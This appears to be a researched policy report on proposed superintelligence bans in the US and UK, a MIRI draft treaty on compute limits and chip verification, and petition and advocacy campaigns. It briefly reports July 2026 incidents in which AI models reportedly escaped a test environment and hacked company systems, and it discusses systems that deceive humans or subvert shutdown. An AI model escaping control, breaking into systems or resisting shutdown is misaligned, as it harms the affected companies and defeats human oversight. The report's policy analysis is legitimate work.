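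### AI that builds AI

The best-known petitions did not ask for a legal limit on self-improvement, so a rule about it would be the bill's biggest departure from them. The published accounts differ on what the rule is.

Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the press release, he said it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Roll Call reports that he pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to modify their own functions, deceive humans, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But Stan, who draws on the official section-by-section summary, calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. The sponsors' own documents differed from the start on systems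 that can subvert shutdown commands. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, listed these systems under the ban, while the one-page summary had the agency supervise the removal of that capability.

A ban on self-modification would make it illegal for a company to build a system of any size that can modify itself. If self-modification is only a warning sign, the company has broken no law until the department notices and decides to act.

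A literal ban on systems able to deceive humans could cover nearly every chatbot on the market, because any fluent language model can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, so the warning-sign version is more plausible, for deception at least. His statements about AI developing new AI are harder to read that way, and they suggest that he, at any rate, wants a prohibition.

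"Modify its own functions" is also a poor description of recursive self-improvement. It excludes a system that writes the training code for its successor without altering itself, though such a system fits Good's argument. It includes an AI office assistant that rewrites its own instructions after a complaint, which no one fears will cause an intelligence explosion. A rule against AI that designs more capable AI would describe the mechanism better, but it would need to distinguish a system that runs the research from the coding tools that human researchers already use every day.

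### The British bill's security test

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Its definition, quoted in Mondaq (2026), covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities as they carry out their functions. The bill does not compare AI with human intelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* notes that the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped with the draft. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law.

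This avoids the question of which humans to use for comparison. Because the wording is "can", it also doesn't matter whether the system has done any harm or is inclined to. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be illegal if it could push the authorities aside.

The weak point of the definition is the word "circumvent", because ordinary criminals circumvent the authorities all the time. An AI system that could do nothing but hack might still be capable of serious damage if it let a hostile state get past British cyber defences. A court could read the definition narrowly, and much depends on who the "relevant human authorities" are, but as worded the ban might cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent. That would be an odd result for a superintelligence ban, though people alarmed by the incidents of July 2026 may well think it an advantage.

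A more serious problem is that the ban has to work before a superintelligence exists, because a system that fully meets the definition can defeat the officials who would enforce the ban. The American bill has the same problem. It requires the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and a machine able to disempower humanity might prevent that.

The British draft would control "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could go into developing a superintelligence. According to Mondaq, the authorities would monitor and restrict these so that they can't contribute materially to one. In the American bill, a precursor is a worrying ability in a system that already exists. A warehouse full of AI chips would presumably be a precursor only under the British definition.

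The effect of the British rule would depend on what counts as a material contribution to a superintelligence. Almost anything in computing could contribute, including electricity, textbooks and gaming hardware, and restricting all of it would be absurd. An official could reasonably produce very different laws by setting the limit at large clusters of AI chips or at any AI system able to do AI research.

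New criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, would support the ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government would also have a duty to seek an international agreement for a global ban, but the domestic ban wouldn't depend on reaching one.

When Sobel introduced the bill, he told the House of Commons that superintelligent AI would be capable of "improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". The definition that Mondaq quotes includes none of these abilities. Under it, self-improvement would be illegal only if it produced a system that could damage national security, though the controls on precursors might apply earlier.

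### Chips and thresholds in a draft treaty

At the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), four MIRI researchers presented a way to carry out the prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence had called for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Inspectors would not have to apply this definition, because the agreement would restrict training, chips and research.

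The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the figure in the American bill and would rule out even new models well behind the frontier. The researchers estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. People could keep using existing AI that is considered safe.

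The researchers argue that verification is possible because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The participating governments would first locate existing chips using sales and shipping records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory to prevent smuggling. Then they would check how the owners use the chips, particularly whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips at first. Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might later allow fewer inspections and a wider range of permitted uses.

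Outside monitored facilities, nobody could concentrate more computing power than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Even at 10^15 useful operations a second each, a generous estimate, sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, almost two years to reach 10^24, and twenty years to reach 10^25. A person with a legal cluster could therefore evade the approval process for a small run, but an illegal run above the upper threshold would be very slow unless the person secretly combined many clusters.

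Better algorithms would gradually make the permitted runs more powerful. The treaty therefore also restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, which might include work on training large models on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible and compare them with existing controls on nuclear and chemical weapons research. Research is much harder to police than chips, because two people can work on an algorithm at a whiteboard, while an AI data centre is large and uses a lot of power.

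A coalition led by the United States and China would run the treaty, and both countries would sit on its executive council from the beginning. The aim is to halt progress, possibly for decades, before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research. The researchers acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think the design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that new methods of AI development could weaken it. The published accounts of the two bills contain nothing as detailed about detecting violations.

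### Three systems under the rules

GPT-4 is a useful test because it was the cutoff in the 2023 pause letter. OpenAI has never published its training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the American bill's threshold, a narrow margin for such an uncertain estimate. If the estimate is right, OpenAI could keep offering GPT-4 during the pause but couldn't modify it. Training such a model again would exceed the MIRI treaty's limit twentyfold. GPT-4 would fall below the threshold in an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), which Congress Docket gives as 10^26. That bill concerned testing, not a pause, and changing its threshold would have required a rule from the energy secretary and the approval of Congress.

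Public data on the training compute of frontier models in September 2026 are sparse, but the pause and the treaty's upper limit would almost certainly both apply to a new flagship model. Even if the leading developers had only doubled their training compute each year since GPT-4's release, training a new flagship would have taken more than 10^26 operations, and actual growth has been much faster.

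The bans are harder to apply to current models. These models beat people at some long and difficult tasks and fail at others, so the result of the American test of human performance depends on which people and subjects are chosen. The disempowerment test probably excludes them, since even Jacob Coxon said that today's models pose no risk of extinction. Under the British definition, a prosecutor could cite the July break-ins as evidence that such models can circumvent human controls. But those controls belonged to companies, and the prosecutor would also have to show that the models could defeat public authorities and seriously damage national security.

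The third system is a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or 3 × 10^23 operations in total. The model searches for better training methods and uses them to build a successor of the same size, which then repeats the process.

| Rule | GPT-4 | Frontier model, September 2026 | Small self-improving model |
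|---|---|---|---|
| American ban: human performance | Probably not | Depends on the comparison | Not at first |
| American ban: disempowerment | No | Probably not | Not at first |
| American pause: 10^25 operations | Yes, narrowly | Yes | No |
| American precursor rule | Only on a very literal reading | Probably, if it is a ban | Yes, if it is a ban and includes building a successor |
| British ban: national security | Almost certainly not | Arguable | Not at first |
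| British precursor controls | Possibly | Probably | Possibly, as a resource for AI research |
| MIRI treaty: training limits | New training prohibited | New training prohibited | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI treaty: research limits | Little effect on using it | Would restrict work on a successor | Would probably prohibit the project |

The small model is below the American threshold by a factor of more than thirty. If the department counted each generation separately, the model could continue indefinitely without triggering the pause. If it counted all the training in the chain, the total would pass 10^25 at the 34th generation. It is unclear from the published accounts which method applies. Under either method, the two bans would apply to the model only after it had become the kind of system they were meant to prevent.

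So the American threshold and the treaty's upper limit apply to GPT-4, which few people now fear, but not to a small model that repeats the process Good described. The treaty's lower threshold would subject the small model to approval and monitoring. Otherwise, only the rules on precursors and research deal with it directly, and these are the vaguest parts of all three texts. But the example may overstate the danger from small models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration without more computing power, and frontier development still takes thousands of chips. For now, a compute threshold probably covers most projects that could start an intelligence explosion.

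### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Sceptics can object that no law could define superintelligence adequately. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, experts have no agreed test for it, and Mondaq notes that even "artificial intelligence" lacks a universally accepted definition. Developers would have to guess what a vague law prohibits, and they could get around a precise one by building something just outside its definition. Ordinary usage won't help a court much either. Common Dreams reports that the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

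Supporters can reply that laws often leave their boundaries to expert judgement. English law requires doctors, lawyers and architects to use reasonable skill and care. No statute lists every careless act, so courts decide case by case whether a professional has met the standard. Pinsent Masons reports that a British legal taskforce expects the meaning of that standard to change as professionals use AI. A department with a scientific board could likewise decide case by case what counts as superintelligence, and judges could review its decisions.

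The worked example supports the objection to the American performance test as it stands. Two honest experts with identical test results could disagree about whether a model is a superintelligence because they had compared it with different people. More expertise wouldn't settle the disagreement, since the choice of comparison is a policy decision. Congress could make that decision in one sentence by naming the group of people and a procedure for choosing the subjects, so the problem is a drafting fault and doesn't show that a definition is impossible.

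The disempowerment test and the British security test have clearer meanings, but nobody can safely run an experiment to see whether a system is able to overthrow a government. Experts would have to infer it from weaker evidence, such as performance in simulated attacks. Unlike surgeons who testify about another surgeon's conduct, they have no experience of superintelligence to calibrate their inferences.

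The analogy with professional care also fails because the punishments differ. A careless architect usually pays damages, while a developer who misjudges the American definition could go to prison for 20 years. Courts in both countries expect criminal laws to give fair warning of what they forbid. The supporters' reply is therefore much stronger for permits than for the bans. If a developer has to submit a plan and wait for an answer, the experts make the difficult judgement in advance, and the crime is simply going ahead without permission. The compute threshold then only determines who must apply. Because GPT-4 is just above it, OpenAI would have to apply and perhaps face a delay.

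S. 2938 would instead collect evidence first. Its text on Congress.wiki proposes a testing programme to give Congress data for later regulation. The programme would have to examine systems that work for long stretches without supervision, think at least as well as people in most fields and might alter themselves to escape human control, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The tests could show which parts of a definition officials can measure, which would make a later ban easier to draft and fairer to enforce. They would be less useful for a system that nobody can control, because the most convincing result would require that system to exist already.

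## How many people have signed

By late July 2026, 71,390 people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence. An official British petition with nearly the same demand had 63 signatures at the start of June. Most British people had probably never heard of the petition, so the low count doesn't show a lack of interest. Signature totals usually depend less on public opinion than on who may sign, how many of those people hear about the appeal and how easy it is to sign.

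| Kind | Appeal | Signatures | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | 31,810 | August 2026 |
| Open letter | Statement on Superintelligence, named signatories at launch | Between 700 and 900 | 22 October 2025 |
| Open letter | Statement on Superintelligence | 71,390 | 26 July 2026 |
| Open letter | *Pacing the Frontier*, around launch | 1,134 | 28 July 2026 |
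| Open letter | *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,386 | 6 October 2026 |
| Click-to-sign petition | The Human Statement | 340,000 | September 2026 |
| Click-to-sign petition | Support for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 645 | 18 September 2026 |
| Click-to-sign petition | International halt to superhuman AI | 133 | 3 October 2026 |
| Click-to-sign petition | AI rules, including a ban on recursive self-improvement | 1,394 | 19 October 2026 |
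| Click-to-sign petition | Binding federal AI safety law | 29,455 | 26 October 2026 |
| Official British petition | New AI regulations, for fear of the singularity | 11 | Closed, 2017–2019 parliament |
| Official British petition | Global moratorium on AI development | 145 | Closed 28 December 2023 |
| Official British petition | Ban on AI until an international framework exists | 243 | Closed 2 November 2025 |
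| Official British petition | Global ban on superintelligence | 63 | 3 June 2026, still open |
| Official British petition | Ban on new AI data centres | 4,115 | 2 September 2026, still open |

### From 700 names to 71,390

News reports from the launch of the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 give different numbers of signatories. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) gives more than 700, and The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) gives more than 800. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reports "more than 1,300 and counting", and The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reports more than 2,000. The Future of Life Institute claimed on X the same day that over 15,000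 people had signed. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, put the number above 29,000 during launch week.

All of these figures could be right, because journalists checked the counter at different times as members of the public signed. AFP described its 700 as scientists, political figures and celebrities, so the institute had probably approached them before the launch. The first number mostly covers invited signatories and the second includes everybody else, so the increase from 700 to 15,000 in a day does not show a twentyfold rise in support.

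The statement had "almost 65,000" signatures by the end of October, according to the text of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, though the headline gives a slightly higher figure. The total then grew little, reaching 71,390 nine months later by the institute's count on the statement's site, so about 90% of the signatories had signed in the first ten days. Perhaps the people who already worried about superintelligence signed immediately and left few others to recruit, or perhaps most people only sign things that are in the news. In either case, the total is a poor guide to how opinion changed over those nine months. The July count is also too early to show any effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September.

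In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed the statement among its open letters with 134,015 signatories, 62,625 more than the statement's own site showed a month later. Growth can't explain the difference, since the later count is lower, and the institute gives no reason for it on either page. The larger number might include unconfirmed signatures or ones that partner organisations collected, but this is a guess. The list also dates the statement to 22 September 2025, a month before the launch, so its details may not be very reliable. The lower figure is safer to quote because it comes from the page where people sign, and that page gives a partial breakdown: 5,000 of the signatures come from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaign organisation.

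The count for the 2023 pause letter is clearer. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, an AFP report from March 2026, puts it at more than 30,000. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* listed 31,810 signatures in May 2026, and the institute's page for the letter showed the same number in August. That page still has a button for new signatures, but the total seems effectively final.

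### Employees and click-to-sign campaigns

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, had more than 1,100 signatories at launch, according to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on 28 July has 1,134, and thezvi gives 1,224 a day after the launch. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) reports 1,386 by 6 October. Most people signed almost at once, as with the Statement on Superintelligence.

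Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign, so even a smaller total would be impressive. The share of eligible employees who signed would be more informative, but there is no agreed headcount from which to calculate it. Signing was probably also less risky than joining a real revolt against management, since company leaders signed the same text. Shivam lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and both companies endorsed the letter. But almost a quarter of the signatories in akrolsmir's copy withheld their names, so some of them apparently still saw a risk.

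Ekō's *The Human Statement*, a much broader appeal, has the largest total in the table. In September 2026, it claimed 340,000 signatures towards a target of one million. It promotes *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 34 principles on matters from corporate accountability to the labelling of AI-made content. The declaration's own list had about 900 named people and 313 organisations in July. A second sign-up page, Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI*, also aims for a million signatures. Its supporters endorse a short text about protecting "human dignity, creativity, work and relationships" and holding AI companies accountable. The text doesn't mention superintelligence or a ban, so these signatures aren't evidence of support for a ban.

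*AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* asks the US Congress for a binding AI safety law. Staff of the petition site Care2 wrote it after the public warnings of mid-September 2026. By 26 October, about six weeks later, it had 29,455 signatures, almost as many as the 2023 pause letter, though few people would call the two equally influential.

Smaller campaigns use Resistbot, an American service that sends people's messages to their elected officials. The petition *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* asks senators to co-sponsor the Sanders bill. A user started it on 10 September, and 645 people had signed by 18 September. Another, *POTUS must care for humanity and halt AI superhuman intelligence development*, is addressed to state governors and legislatures and had 133 signers on 3 October.

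Resistbot's *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It's Too Late* had 1,394 signers on 19 October. Unlike the best-known appeals, it demands a ban on recursive self-improvement until independently verified safety standards exist. But the ban would cover only "autonomous, unapproved cycles" of self-improvement, which is much like the exception that the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggested.

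### Official petitions in Britain

On the British Parliament's petition site, petitions normally stay open for six months. If a petition gets 10,000 signatures, the government has to respond in writing. At 100,000, Parliament considers it for a debate but may not hold one. The government doesn't have to do what the petitioners want in either case.

No petition in the table about superintelligence or a general halt to AI has come close to 10,000 signatures. The petition about the singularity got 11. Parallel Parliament's *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology* lists 145 for a petition that closed in December 2023, the year of the pause letter. Its author wanted development to stop until AI safety research had caught up. Birkett's (2025) *Ban AI until there is an international framework for its use* got 243. He submitted it in December 2024, but it didn't open for signatures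 until the following May.

Woolley's petition for a global ban on superintelligence had 63 signatures on 3 June 2026. It stayed open until 20 September, so that isn't its final total. Coxon's resignation twelve days before the deadline may have brought in some late supporters, but the petition would have needed almost 10,000 more signatures to get a response.

These numbers are low even compared with those for obscure causes. Parallel Parliament also lists a petition for access to flour without added folic acid, which had 2,410 signatures, and one to end the testing of products on dogs and other animals, which had 108,036.

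Some petitions are rejected before they open for signatures. Parliament's petitions staff rejected *Call for international halt to Artificial General Intelligence research* because they couldn't tell what the author wanted the British government or Parliament to do. (Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The author had explained at length why such AI is dangerous and written that "we must consider halting" it, but hadn't said who should take which step. The staff rejected *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence* for nearly the same reason, and added that the requested action might not be the responsibility of the British authorities.

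The petitions were rejected because of the form of the request, which implies no view about the danger. Woolley's petition had a similar aim but was accepted because he asked the government to *seek* an agreement, which a single government can do. The second rejection seems harsher than the first. The petitioner told the reader to "start an international coalition", but suggested in the details that Parliament should debate forming one. Adding a sentence that named the government would probably have been enough to get the petition accepted.

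Lidstone's *Ban the construction of new AI data centres* got 4,115 signatures between 11 August and 2 September 2026, or about 187 a day. If Woolley's petition ran for the usual six months, it had been open for about eleven weeks by early June and was getting fewer than one signature a day. Both petitions were on the same site under the same rules, so eligibility and ease of signing can't account for the difference.

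Lidstone objects to the data centres' use of water and electricity, their greenhouse gas emissions and their noise. People who live near a proposed site have an obvious reason to sign and neighbours to pass the link to, but a petition for a treaty against a machine that doesn't exist yet has no local residents to draw on. Lidstone's petition also opened after the hacking incidents of July 2026, while Woolley's count dates from before them. The comparison suggests that data centres are easier to organise against, but the difference may also be due to the publicity each petition got.

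### How the sites check names

The best-known failure to verify signatures came at the launch of the 2023 pause letter, which listed people who hadn't signed it. One was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly denied signing and said he disagreed with the letter's premise. The Future of Life Institute kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones while it caught up on verifying them.

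LeCun could correct the record because he is famous and people told him about it. A false entry under a less well-known name would probably stay on the list. False signatures damaged the letter's credibility, but they need not have much effect on the total. Even if one signature in twenty were false, more than 30,000 would remain.

The institute now calls a signature "verified" if it has been in direct contact with the signer or if the signer has publicly declared online that they signed. Other published signatures go through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. These rules cover the names the institute publishes, and it's less clear how much the other signatures are checked. When the statement came out, a forum user called plex thought that signatures on the Ekō version were checked less and were included in the main total. The statement's site confirms that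 they are included, so someone who signed both versions could be counted twice unless the organisers compared the two lists.

The Center for AI Safety used email or personal contact to confirm who had signed its one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. It also screened people for their standing before publishing their names, which kept the list short and made each name more significant.

On the British Parliament's site, signers declare that they are British citizens or UK residents, give a postcode and confirm by clicking a link in an email. Parliament can then show how many signatures came from each constituency, which helps MPs judge whether any signers are their voters. Ekō's form for *Say No To Reckless AI* requires only a name, an email address and a country. On Resistbot, a person can sign by texting a code to a short number.

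None of these systems normally proves who somebody is. An email check shows that someone controls an address, and one person can have several. Outsiders can't check the anonymous signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* and have to trust the organisers.

### What makes a total large

A petition's signature count is roughly the number of people who see it multiplied by the share who sign. Suppose ten million people see an open letter and one in 200 signs, while 10,000 people see an official petition and one in 50 signs. The letter gets 50,000 signatures and the petition gets 200, although the petition's readers were four times as likely to sign. Without knowing how many people saw each appeal, nobody can tell whether a small total reflects low support or a small audience.

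Organisers can buy some of this attention. Resistbot charges $10 to promote a petition by text message to an estimated 160 people and $500 to reach about 8,420, or around six cents each. TAG24 reports that the Future of Life Institute started an $8 million advertising campaign in five American states in March 2026, the month the Pro-Human AI Declaration came out. If signatures increased after spending like this, that would be evidence that the advertising worked, but opinion might not have changed.

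Audience figures can also be mistaken for signature counts. In October 2026, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* invited people to sign a call for a global slowdown, led by online video creators with a combined total of over 300 million subscribers. Diario TI points out that this total is not a count of unique people or signatures. One person can subscribe to several of the channels, and subscribing to a channel for its science experiments doesn't imply support for a treaty. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the campaign and plans to deliver its signatures to legislators, gave no signature total when it announced the launch.

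Eligibility rules particularly limit how many people can sign official petitions. If one in ten of the Statement on Superintelligence's 71,390 signatories were eligible to sign a British petition, and all of them did, it would have about 7,100 signatures, too few for a government response. Even the worldwide total would be too small for Parliament to consider a debate. A British campaigner with limited time might reasonably decide that an open letter is a better use of it, which would leave official petitions to individuals without an organisation behind them.

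Allowing for some false and duplicate names, a large total shows that at least that many people were willing to add their names to a demand, but finding out what share of the public agrees requires a survey of a representative sample. A small total doesn't show opposition, since neither people who disagree with a petition nor people who have never heard of it sign it.

As with the employees' letter, people sign the same text for very different reasons. On Team Human's site, the creator of the channel Joseph's Machines says he signed because hundreds of AI models had escaped a test environment and hacked a real company. Lindsay Nikole says she signed to protect the environment and out of worry about critical thinking and creativity, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation made with AI. All three have asked for a global slowdown, but only the first mentions AI escaping human control,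 and none mentions an intelligence explosion.

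## Who runs the campaigns and how they promote them

Five non-profit organisations do most of the work on the petitions and draft laws, and their resources are very unequal. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025. PauseAI, which organises street protests, said it had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023.

| Organisation | Main part in the campaigns | Money | Where it comes from |
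|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Open letters, polls, advertising, grants | $46.2 million spent in 2025 | Largely a gift from Vitalik Buterin in 2021 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | A bestselling book, a draft treaty | About $7.1 million spent in 2025 | Individual donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Center for AI Safety | The 2023 extinction statement | $6.7 million in revenue in 2022 | Mostly the Good Ventures foundation |
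| ControlAI | Briefings for lawmakers, draft bills | At least €110,001 in gifts to its American arm, February to December 2025 | Secure Future Research, for the American arm |
| PauseAI | Protests and local groups | Less than $600,000 in total since 2023 | Donations, grants and merchandise |

### The organisations and their donors

The Future of Life Institute began in 2014, and Elon Musk soon gave it money for a programme of research grants on AI safety. It stayed small for years, and in 2020 it raised less than half a million dollars, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of its American tax returns. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. This was nearly all of the $670.5 million the institute received in contributions that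 year. The institute lost about $214 million on the sale of assets in 2021 and 2022, presumably because the cryptocurrency fell in value before it could sell. The gift was therefore worth much less than $665.8 million, but still far more than any of the other organisations has received.

The Future of Life Institute can draw on more money than its recent tax returns show. It gave $372.7 million to other charities in 2022 and had only $6.3 million in assets at the end of 2024. In 2025 it spent over seven times that amount while doing little fundraising. According to its *Finances* page, an endowment covered the difference, and part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment. Most of that money is presumably in a related organisation, like the one that paid the institute's president, Max Tegmark, in 2023 and 2024.

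More than half of the 2025 spending, $26.7 million, went to other charities as grants. The institute spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, less than the $8 million budget of a single advertising campaign in early 2026.

MIRI was working on AI in 2000, although the Future of Life Institute calls itself the world's oldest AI think tank. MIRI spent about two decades on technical research into how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, then turned to warning people that the race to build it was heading for disaster. In 2025 its president Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller but cost more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI had about seven people working on communications, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a separate team working on treaties and verification (MIRI, 2025).

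At the end of that year MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It sought $6 million but raised only $3.4 million, despite a bestseller and millions of views. Nearly half of the money raised was a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The shortfall didn't threaten MIRI, which had $10 million in reserve.

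The Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022, depends heavily on Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to the centre in 2023 and 2024, of which Good Ventures gave $9.2 million. Cause IQ, a similar database, lists a Good Ventures grant of $5.2 million alongside the centre's 2022 accounts.

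ControlAI's finances are harder to follow. Its *About Us* page describes a company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) organisation in the United States, a type of non-profit that can lobby extensively and doesn't have to publish its donors' names. Germany requires lobbyists to disclose more. In the lobby register of the German Bundestag (2026), the American arm declared gifts of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025, all or nearly all from a donor called Secure Future Research. The entry doesn't show where that donor got its money or what the British company's income was.

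Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as an online network of volunteers. PauseAI Global's *Legal Information* gives February 2024 as the founding date of the Dutch charity behind it, whose board members are unpaid. PauseAI now has national groups in more than 15 countries, and most of these groups rely on volunteers. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. The British group costs about £100,000 a year, according to Miller, who writes on its behalf. The global organisation had paid the full amount but could do so only until mid-2026, so the British group had to look for its own donors.

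General campaign groups began promoting AI petitions in 2025 and 2026. Ekō collected signatures for the Statement on Superintelligence alongside the Future of Life Institute, then ran The Human Statement, the largest petition so far. Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, asks people to support the Sanders bill in its petition *Congress*. Groups like these can reach supporters who joined them over polluted water or corporate misconduct and may never have heard of an intelligence explosion. They also have political associations. The Food & Water Watch petition, for example, is on a page branded by Daily Kos, a website for Democratic activists, which will do little to win Republican votes for the bill.

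### How the Future of Life Institute launched its statement

The Future of Life Institute recruited several hundred signatories before the Statement on Superintelligence came out on 22 October 2025, and it chose them for range as well as fame. Hardin (2026) lists them by field in the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. They include the conservatives Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, a broadcaster, the Democrat Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, Nobel laureates, actors and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed.

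The text had only thirty words, so the signatories could explain it to their own audiences in their own way. Even so, Stephen Fry, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore all argued that people can get what they want from AI without superintelligence. This argument is useful for a broad coalition because it lets signatories support a prohibition without seeming hostile to technology or medical research. Hardin wrote that the signatories were calling for controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development". That understates the proposal, which would forbid the leading companies from building what they say they want to build.

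The institute published a national opinion poll on the same day as the statement. Journalists therefore got one press release with famous names, the poll result and quotations from eleven signatories outside the institute. The poll helped the campaign because "strong public buy-in" is one of the statement's two conditions, and the institute could immediately say that this condition had not been met.

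Tegmark overstated the poll's findings when he announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from subtracting the 5% who supported the current state of unregulated development from 100%. That leaves everyone who chose another answer, including anyone who was unsure, which is a much broader group than people who reject a race. The press release also defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the one on the statement's site.

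Once the news was out, the Future of Life Institute let the public sign the statement, and thousands of people did so the same day. The institute also promoted it in its newsletter, which has more than 60,000 subscribers, and pointed readers to a video about it by the YouTube channel Siliconversations. The Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* all covered the launch. Other prominent people also signed, and by the end of the month the institute counted eight Nobel laureates, up from the five it had announced.

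Collecting several hundred names before the launch probably helped. Few well-known people want to be among the first to sign an unknown petition, and few newspapers would report on one. The names let the institute present the launch as news, and the public then signed because of the coverage. But this also meant that the institute had chosen the coalition journalists wrote about. The presence of both Bannon and Rice on the list is good evidence that the demand can appeal to people on both sides of American politics, but it gives little indication of how many people on either side agree.

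### ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers

ControlAI starts with lawmakers. Its staff wrote to every British lawmaker, most of whom had never heard from them, and asked for a meeting. There they explained why superintelligence might cause human extinction and asked the lawmaker to support the campaign publicly. ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, so a lawmaker who worries about looking eccentric can see which colleagues have agreed.

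ControlAI also puts pressure on parliamentarians through their constituents. Its website helps people write to their representatives, and ControlAI partly credits these messages for its support in Parliament. It also wrote the bill that Alex Sobel brought to the House of Commons in September 2026, so the more than 70 parliamentarians who urged the prime minister to adopt it that month did not have to agree on a text first.

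ControlAI (2026) published unusually detailed figures on this work. Except where noted, they cover December 2024 to January 2026.

| Activity | ControlAI's count |
|---|---|
| Lawmakers briefed, by March 2026 | 279 |
| US congressional offices briefed, by March 2026 | More than 90 |
| British lawmakers supporting the campaign | More than 110 |
| Share of briefed British lawmakers who went on to support it | About half |
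| People who contacted American or British lawmakers through its tools | More than 30,000 |
| Messages they sent | More than 160,000 |
| Videos made with online creators | 14 |
| Media publications resulting from its work | 18 |

This is a lot of work for fewer than 15 people, and the number of supporters is impressive because politicians take a risk by giving their names. Half of the lawmakers who met ControlAI agreed, but those who accept a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, so ControlAI shouldn't expect the same rate from the rest. Its supporters are still fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. Each person sent about five messages on average, so counting messages makes the campaign look several times larger than counting people.

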